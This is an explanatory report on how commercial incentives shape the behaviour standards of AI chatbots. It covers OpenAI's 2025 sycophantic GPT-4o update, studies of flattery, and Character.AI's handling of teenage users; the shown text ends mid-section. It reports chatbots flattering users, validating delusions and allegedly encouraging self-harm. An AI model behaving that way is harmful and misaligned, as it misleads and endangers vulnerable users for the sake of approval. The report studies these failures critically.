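# Commercial incentives and the behaviour standards of AI products

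## How companies decide the way an AI product behaves

Companies that sell AI products decide how those products behave, within the limits of the law and their own technical skill. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude answers some requests and refuses others. It may praise or criticise a user's business plan, and it may or may not treat a fourteen-year-old differently from an adult. A behaviour standard is any rule about such conduct, whether the company writes it down or builds it in by training. These companies also need users, customers and investors, and what those groups will pay for affects the standards.

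A company can set a standard in a document, in training, in the software and contracts around the model, or when it decides whether to release the model. These methods differ in how quickly they work, who controls them and how much an outsider can see.

### The written specification

A model specification is a developer's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes and revises it. Some of the rules are hard rules, which no user or business customer can override. For example, the model should refuse to help with a bomb however the user phrases the request. Most rules are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. The model should not normally insult people, for instance, but it should roast a user who asks for it.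 It should also write a business plan for a tobacco company without moralizing if a user wants one. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's hard rules come first, then the instructions of the business that built the product, then the user's.

Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec. Staff from research, product, safety, policy, legal and communications give input, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. Reasons for revision include public complaints, faults found in testing, and new products, so commercial plans routinely influence the document. In the Model Spec, OpenAI says that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves some room for interpretation, since somebody has to judge what time on the site is beneficial.

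A specification describes the behaviour a company intends its models to have. OpenAI writes its specification to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that training can lag behind the document or produce behaviour that contradicts it.

### Training

An AI product's behaviour comes largely from training. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing but has no consistent way of behaving. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next steps. The company first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or by earlier models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI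 uses several of these scores, called reward signals, at once. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

The weights on those signals matter as much as the signals themselves. Suppose a user shows a model a poor business plan, and its answers are scored on accuracy and user approval. A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy is weighted 0.8 and approval 0.2, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.58. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60. The new weights change the product's behaviour even though no rule has been rewritten and the specification may still forbid sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

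Commercial measures can influence a model through the rewards used to train it. A developer could in principle directly reward engagement, meaning how often, how long and how regularly people use a product. Thumbs-up ratings are a related but milder signal. OpenAI added a reward signal based on these ratings to the training of a ChatGPT update in April 2025, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering.

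### Prompts, filters and contracts

Companies can also change how a product behaves without retraining the model, for example by editing the system prompt. This is a set of instructions that a company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, and it is quick to change. When OpenAI wanted to curb the behaviour of that April update, it rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the older model on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI writes the system prompt for ChatGPT, but a bank or games studio that builds on the same model writes its own instructions within OpenAI's rules.

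Filters are separate programs that inspect a user's request or a model's answer and block what they classify as dangerous. A company can tighten or relax them without retraining the model. Finally, the usage policy is the part of the contract that tells customers what they may use a model for. Its effect depends on whether the company looks for violations and acts on them, and acting costs money. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). For the first half of the year alone, that is roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion.

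Research staff presumably control the reward signals, product staff the system prompt, and legal and policy staff the contract, but companies seldom publish the arrangement. For *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. They found that none of the four named a staff member, manager or director who was accountable for responsible conduct. They also found little in the technical documents about how a company turns its terms of use into training.

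### The decision to launch

Before a release, OpenAI tests a candidate model on mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff also talk to it, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in the spring of 2025 these dealt mostly with malicious users. At that time, OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. For its most capable models, the company also checks whether a release could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. This check is part of its safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.

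The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons of answers, and "usage patterns". It does not list the patterns, so an outsider cannot tell whether longer or more frequent sessions count in a model's favour. This is the second point at which engagement can shape behaviour, even without bad intent, because managers have a reason to ship a version that people like and use more.

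Managers also watch figures for the whole business, such as reach and retention. The forecasting firm Emarketer, cited in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, expected 36.6% of US internet users to use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% to use Gemini and 5.4% to use Claude. For business customers, companies measure retention by comparing what the same customers spend now with what they spent a year ago. Anthropic put that ratio at about 900% in September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

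A model's benchmark results and reputation relative to its rivals can affect its developer's revenue. OpenAI's revenue stayed flat through October and November 2026, about 20% below the company's own expectations. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributes at least part of this to the poor reception of a new model. When customers react within weeks, a developer has reason to hurry the next release.

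### Where the money comes from

AI developers get their money from subscriptions, advertising, usage-based business fees, government contracts and investors, in proportions that vary considerably. OpenAI is privately held, and the public learns its figures through press reports such as Landymore (2026), *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish accounts, which are summarised in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Franzen (2026), *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that the company has never sold an advertisement.

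| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $50 billion a year, at the rate of November 2026 (Forlini) | $17.0 billion in July–September 2026 (Nolan) |
| Operating loss, latest reported quarter | $13.5 billion (Landymore) | $0.57 billion (Nolan) |
| Sales charged by usage | Share not published | 80% of revenue, first half of 2026 (Franzen) |
| Advertising | "Scaling rapidly", amount not published (Forlini) | None (Rijo) |

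OpenAI's revenue figure is a projection. According to Landymore, it adds income from current subscriptions to a forecast of a year's usage. Anthropic's figure is revenue for a completed quarter, and four such quarters would total about $68 billion.

A subscriber pays the same fee for ten questions a month or ten thousand, while the developer pays for the computing power used by every answer. In narrow accounting terms, the most profitable subscriber renews every month and asks few questions. Subscriptions therefore reward developers for whatever keeps people from cancelling, which may be good work but may also be habit or emotional attachment.

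A developer that sells advertising has a direct financial interest in engagement, because more frequent and longer visits create more places to put advertisements. Anthropic has not sold advertising, and Rijo found no sign in the company's prospectus that it plans to start.

Business customers mostly pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so growth comes from giving the model longer jobs. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the programming tool Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's sales and described customers deploying more agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. These customers want accuracy and predictable conduct, and care little about charm. They also have bargaining power. Nolan reported that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million over twelve months, but that the top five supplied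 about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that nearly half of its revenue passed through the cloud marketplaces of its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many customers have made no long-term commitment, so a needless refusal or a damaging error can send their work to a rival.

The value of government contracts is harder to estimate. Agencies reward security and reliability, and also a willingness to permit the uses they want, so a company's usage policy can become part of the negotiation. Anthropic lists a legal fight with the US Department of War among the risks to its business.

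Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, by Rijo's account, against total revenue of about $21 billion since its first commercial sales in 2023. Investors on that scale are paying for future growth, so they reward fast releases, a growing market share and a believable claim to the best model. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, which adds to the pressure to grow. Its legal form somewhat counters this pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI.

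### Costs that fall on outsiders

Some effects of a chatbot's behaviour are externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, so the developer has little reason to count them. Suppose a café owner pays for a chatbot and has it write forty fake reviews of the café across the street. The owner is satisfied and the developer keeps its fee, but the rival loses trade. If the chatbot refuses, the rival benefits without paying, and the developer may lose a subscriber. Left to itself, the market will therefore supply too few refusals of this sort. Formal models of safety investment are meant to measure this shortfall.

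Users can leave a product that harms them, but the threat of losing customers works best against faults that customers notice. Flattery is pleasant, and someone misled by a chatbot may not find out for months.

### Alone, together or by law

A firm can adopt a standard on its own, as OpenAI did with the Model Spec. This is quick, but the firm bears the whole cost and can reverse the decision when the cost rises. Firms can also agree on a standard, so that none gains an advantage by holding out, but this works only if all of them join and comply. Firms seem willing to adopt some standards only if others do too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus that the company would host outside evaluators on its own but would slow its development of the most capable models only if the rest of the industry did the same (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,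 2026).

Law also binds companies that would not act voluntarily, and liability can make them bear losses suffered by users or outsiders. Aaronson and Moreno cite a Canadian case in which Air Canada was held responsible for misinformation from its chatbot. In practice, voluntary action and legal pressure overlap. After the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into child safety, OpenAI voluntarily set up an eight-person committee of experts on users' mental well-being.

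Companies and scholars disagree about how the market affects AI behaviour standards when nobody compels companies to adopt them. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented a revision that stressed users' freedom from "arbitrary restrictions". Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes the company's view that developers who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Aaronson and Moreno expect that firms with stronger commitments to users may win over cautious consumers, businesses and regulators. Both views could be right about different customers and different rules, so whether a commercial interest raises or lowers a behaviour standard has to be settled case by case.

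## The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model praised almost anything people told it, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The episode is unusually well documented. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

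### How version HH won

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that this was controversial. Until then, staff had judged a demonstration by whether it impressed people, and some asked why it mattered whether anyone used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

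For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. The changes included fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each user, and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say how much weight each reward signal carried. It also suspected that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

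The company narrowed the candidates to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and gave them to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

An A/B test like this favours whichever version brings more people back, but does not show why they return. Suppose that half of ChatGPT's users normally return the next day. Version A gives more accurate answers, which raises the share to 51%. Version B gives the same answers as before with more praise, which raises it to 52%, so version B is chosen. One test has a limited effect, since it only picks among versions that engineers have already built. But if a company updates its chatbot many times a year and always keeps the version with the higher return rate, the chatbot will gradually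 gain traits that raise that rate, even if nobody wanted them. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests.

Approval ratings influenced HH's training, and return visits helped it win the comparison afterwards. Neither account suggests that OpenAI trained HH directly on return visits.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH a "vibe check". The team said that HH felt off because it did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers found the model "slightly off" but worried more about its tone and style, and that sycophancy was not on the list of things to check. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the fault before the launch.

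OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, but the company's launch checks didn't test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Managers therefore had good numbers in favour of launching and only an impression, with no score to support it, against. They chose to launch, and OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

### The rollback

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of its flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more serious cases. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth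 so clearly and powerfully". By Sunday, two days after the launch, OpenAI had decided to return to an earlier version.

That version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described GG's behaviour as "more balanced", which was presumably true in comparison with HH. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

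GPT-4o remained the default until August. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, and some families have sued. These cases cannot show how common such crises were, or how many would have happened anyway. OpenAI could not have answered either question, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

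Public complaints quickly forced the rollback. Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* reports that usage fell that weekend, so the company seems to have acted on the complaints about HH rather than the figures that had led to its launch. But complaints worked only against flattery obvious enough to laugh at, and GG's version of the same fault lasted about three more months.

OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Weighing long-term satisfaction is a weaker remedy than it sounds, since someone who has grown attached to a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for a long time. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries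 of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

### Why approval is a poor guide

Several groups of researchers have since tested how people react to flattering chatbots. In the best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

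In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the quality of the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher. They often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they do not seem to have knowingly chosen comfort over honesty. A developer relying on a thumbs-up from such a user would conclude that the answer was good.

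The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared a chatbot told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified with one told to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. It did not include a neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer a chatbot that sides with them to one that condemns them, but not that more flattery is always more popular. The researchers also asked participants whether they would return, but did not observe whether they did.

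*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

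Users can also dislike too much flattery. For *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), researchers wrote answers about conflicts at work and in private life, at five levels from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants thought better of neutral or affirmative answers than of critical ones, but their opinion dropped once the answers became sycophantic. The drop was somewhat smaller for some conflicts in personal relationships.

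Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, looked at where an ordinary commercial model sits on this curve. They used system prompts to create three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, one that put accuracy before agreement and two that flattered to different degrees, and compared these with the default model. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each variant to abandon its answers to factual questions. Separately, 200 people discussed policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the variants and rated it on five-point scales.

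| Variant | Correct answers after pressure | Rating for respect, compared with accuracy-first | Rating for satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Unmodified model | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the accuracy-first variant least, although it held on to far more correct answers. They rated the two flattering variants no higher than the unmodified model. A developer who followed these ratings would have no reason to add flattery to the model, but good reason to keep any it already had. Naveed and Fain point out that their prompts changed the chatbot's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so participants may have disliked the way it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a chatbot with a warmer tone might close the ratings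 gap without agreeing more often. They also found no difference in how many messages people exchanged with each variant, which suggests that ratings and engagement do not always move together, at least in a short session.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that the market rewards flattery. About 1,500 people made decisions in tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Before some of these decisions, they talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, either in its ordinary form or with instructions to be more sycophantic. In the ordinary form, 62% of the considerations the chatbots raised supported what the person was inclined to do, compared with 77% in the more sycophantic form. Participants rated the more sycophantic form slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03 points).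 They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference could be chance.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found less harm than most researchers expected. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposing leanings closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive them apart. Users seem to have picked up useful information and discounted some of the flattery. The extra flattery wiped out most of this benefit. However, participants were making economic decisions for a study, and someone who has just quarrelled with a sister may be less ready to discount a chatbot that takes their side.

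The experiments suggest that approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls, and that ordinary models are already near that point. If so, commercial pressure would keep sycophancy at its current level, which reduces accuracy somewhat, but would not push it higher. HH does not fit this pattern well, because it won its A/B test but then struck many people as absurd. Users may like praise in a single answer but tire of it after two days, or the complaints may have come from a vocal minority while most users were content. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to tell which explanation is right.

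### The heaviest users

Two measures favoured HH, approval and how often people came back. OpenAI had some evidence on frequent use before it launched the update. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied how ChatGPT affected people's emotional lives, and they published the results in March 2025.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes in full the main experiment, in which 981 participants used ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use". According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the assigned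 conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use.

That link does not prove that heavy use does harm. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random but let participants decide how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, says that the researchers cannot establish causation here. The participants were all adults who reported on their own feelings, and no group went without a chatbot.

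OpenAI also ran automated checks on nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users, who were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. This makes the problem hard to see in an A/B test. If a new version pleases most people a little and harms one in a thousand, the average improves. The people it harms may even raise the average further, since some of them come back every day.

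### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. OpenAI also began prompting users to take breaks during long sessions.

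Many users hated the change. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) describes GPT-5's tone as "muted", even "emotionless", and people who had grown close to GPT-4o said they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to remove the old model altogether but reversed that decision within 24 hours. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* attributes the reversal to requests from paying customers. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI restored the model for paying users only and said it would monitor its use before deciding when to retire it.

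OpenAI removed a flattering model in April because users complained, and brought one back in August for the same reason. The company evidently responds to users' anger, but that means doing whatever the angriest users want. In August those users were also subscribers, who could cancel. GPT-5 remained the default, so most people kept the less flattering model.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He said the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions. Users could now choose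 a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky", and an erotic mode for adults would follow.

The reporting does not connect the 5% goal to any particular change in behaviour. But OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that these improvements were in place and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put that at about 100,000 people. The percentage probably understates the old model's appeal, because it appears to count all ChatGPT users, most of whom did not pay and so could not choose GPT-4o. Some of its admirers tried to rebuild it at home through the API, which lets outside programmers use OpenAI's models.

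### How much the newer models flatter

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o. The researchers took 14 opening messages about conspiracies, manic or psychotic ideas and home-made science, and had another AI model play a user who held such beliefs. Each conversation ran for 20 turns. They repeated the set for both models, on the ChatGPT website and through the API, which made 56 conversations. Two research assistants marked every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or support for a delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from one to three.

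On the website, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it pushed back. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most often near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a person sinking into a delusion would presumably need it.

The sample is small, with 14 conversations for each combination, and the two assistants' scores agreed only moderately. Simulated users may also behave differently from real ones. Still, a threefold gap is large, and Kirgis and colleagues take it as evidence that flattery depends on companies' choices, since the improvement followed months of public criticism and lawsuits.

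They also found that such choices are hard to monitor from outside. GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, although OpenAI offers that API version to researchers as a stand-in for the website. In August 2025, GPT-5's API version showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the version's name had not changed.

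The broadest evidence on later models comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the main ones on the market in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's inclination than against it, and the average size of this imbalance has not changed significantly since 2024. OpenAI withdrew one extreme version and toned down the next model, but moderate flattery has remained standard across the industry.

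### "Healthy engagement"

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the *Times* that the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals". She said it looks at whether users return, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

This argument has some merit. A person who gets good help with a tax form will probably come back with the next one. Return visits are also a less worrying target than hours spent, because they don't reward a chatbot for dragging out a conversation, and reminders to take a break directly discourage long sessions. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also offer some support. Their participants asked for a chatbot mostly in tasks where they later found it useful, and they preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by about five percentage points.

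But people also return for other reasons. In the experiment with three chatbots, most people wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, but not because its advice was more useful. HH raised the number of daily returns, and OpenAI withdrew it as a mistake. The Code Orange goal had the same weakness. As reported, it counted daily users regardless of why they came, and it was accompanied by a complaint that the safer model was not attracting enough of them.

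OpenAI would need to measure users' wellbeing separately from how often they use ChatGPT to show that their engagement is healthy. It has begun to do this. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI had chosen the categories itself, had not described its method in detail, and had warned that later figures might not be comparable. Without comparable figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the number of people showing these signs rises with the number of daily users.

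In the Georgetown paper, three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies proposed that companies separate "revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", name the executives responsible for sycophancy, and publish who approved each release. They said executives' pay should not reward design choices that retain users at the expense of their safety. They also called for independent auditors to test the models, and for companies to disclose how often a safety review had overruled a commercial priority in the past year.

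This separation might have changed the outcome for HH. The Model Behavior team had doubts but apparently no power to stop the launch, and Turley, whose job included getting people to use ChatGPT more, oversaw the update. An official with a veto and no growth target might have listened to the testers. But in April 2025 OpenAI regarded flattery as a matter of tone, not safety, so the question might never have reached that official. The separation would also leave training unchanged unless it covered the choice of reward signals, where approval first entered. OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch is a partial step, because the company that gains from the launch still makes the judgement. The Georgetown paper doubts that firms will adopt such measures voluntarily, since they may conflict with how the firms make money, and it addresses its list to lawmakers and regulators as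 well.

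## Chatbots for teenagers at Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI

In spring 2025, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had tried a companion chatbot, one designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant, and that about half used one regularly. A company with users this young has to set rules on whether its chatbot may flirt with them and what it should do when they mention suicide. Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all loosened or neglected these rules at first and tightened them later, though they make money in different ways.

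### Character.AI's audience and income

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after building conversational models at Google, which chose not to release them. In a 2023 interview quoted in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Shazeer said that large companies worry about launching products that can say anything. He described the decision as a matter of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain", and thought a startup could move faster. Google had held the technology back to protect its valuable reputation, but Character.AI was new and had little to lose, so it could offer much the same technology to the public in September 2022.

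Users of Character.AI talk to characters that they or the company have created, including celebrities, cartoon figures and self-described therapists. Kentucky cites published figures of more than 20 million monthly users and more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month. That averages roughly 100 minutes per user per month, though a much smaller group probably talks for hours.

Chatting on Character.AI was free, and from May 2023 users could pay for a $9.99 monthly subscription with extras such as better memory. The company added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's report of a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams.

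| | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing costs, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing costs, January–August 2026 | About 7.0 |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | 2.8 |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8–9 |

Subscription revenue of $2.8 million a month implies about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of 20 million users. Each message from the other users cost Character.AI money, and they brought in no revenue until it sold advertising. In the short run, the company therefore lost money on teenagers who chatted for hours without paying.

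Character.AI still had a reason to want that user, because investors were paying for growth. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in 2023 that valued the company at $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). The company announced the deal in March, two months before it began selling subscriptions. In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders, in a deal that the *Wall Street Journal* valued at $2.7 billion. Much of the money went to shareholders. Investors therefore made their return from the technology and the people who built it, before any court had considered what the product did to children.

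### The deaths and the closing of open-ended chat

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company and Google that October, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged the suicide. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in 2023 after confiding in one of the company's chatbots, and her parents sued in September 2025. Character.AI and Google settled the Setzer case in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

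After the first lawsuits, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, reminders about time spent, and reports for parents. Use by under-18s then fell noticeably, according to Dataconomy (2025). If the safeguards caused the fall, the company had learned that protecting teenagers reduced its audience.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day until then, and introduce age checks (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company apologised to them in a statement reproduced in BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, and said it was acting because of "the questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology. It also arranged what the research firm Sacra calls a "guided off-boarding experience"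 with a helpline network, presumably because it expected the loss to upset some of them.

The closure probably cost the company little revenue. State attorneys general count 21 million American accounts at Character.AI, 2.1 million of them held by minors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. If minors brought in as much per account as adults, they supplied about a tenth of revenue, or half a million dollars in the company's best month. The company lost at least sixteen times that amount in August 2026. The estimate of lost revenue could be too low, because some teenagers gave a false age and others would have become paying users as adults. No published figures separate the effect of the closure from that of the company's other troubles.

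Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Koebler reports that legal costs contributed, but that the company itself said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The company had already moved to cheaper chips and replaced its own models with adapted free ones, which 404 Media considered a decline in the product.

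Character.AI spent more on computing than it earned even when teenagers could chat freely, so safety rules did not make it unprofitable. But its finances help explain why a company might put off protections. A startup that loses millions of dollars a month needs to show its next investor a growing audience, and the protections had already made part of Character.AI's audience smaller.

### What Kentucky alleges

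Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its two founders in January 2026. Much of the first public version of the complaint was blacked out. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October, and Horwitz (2026) described its contents for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*.

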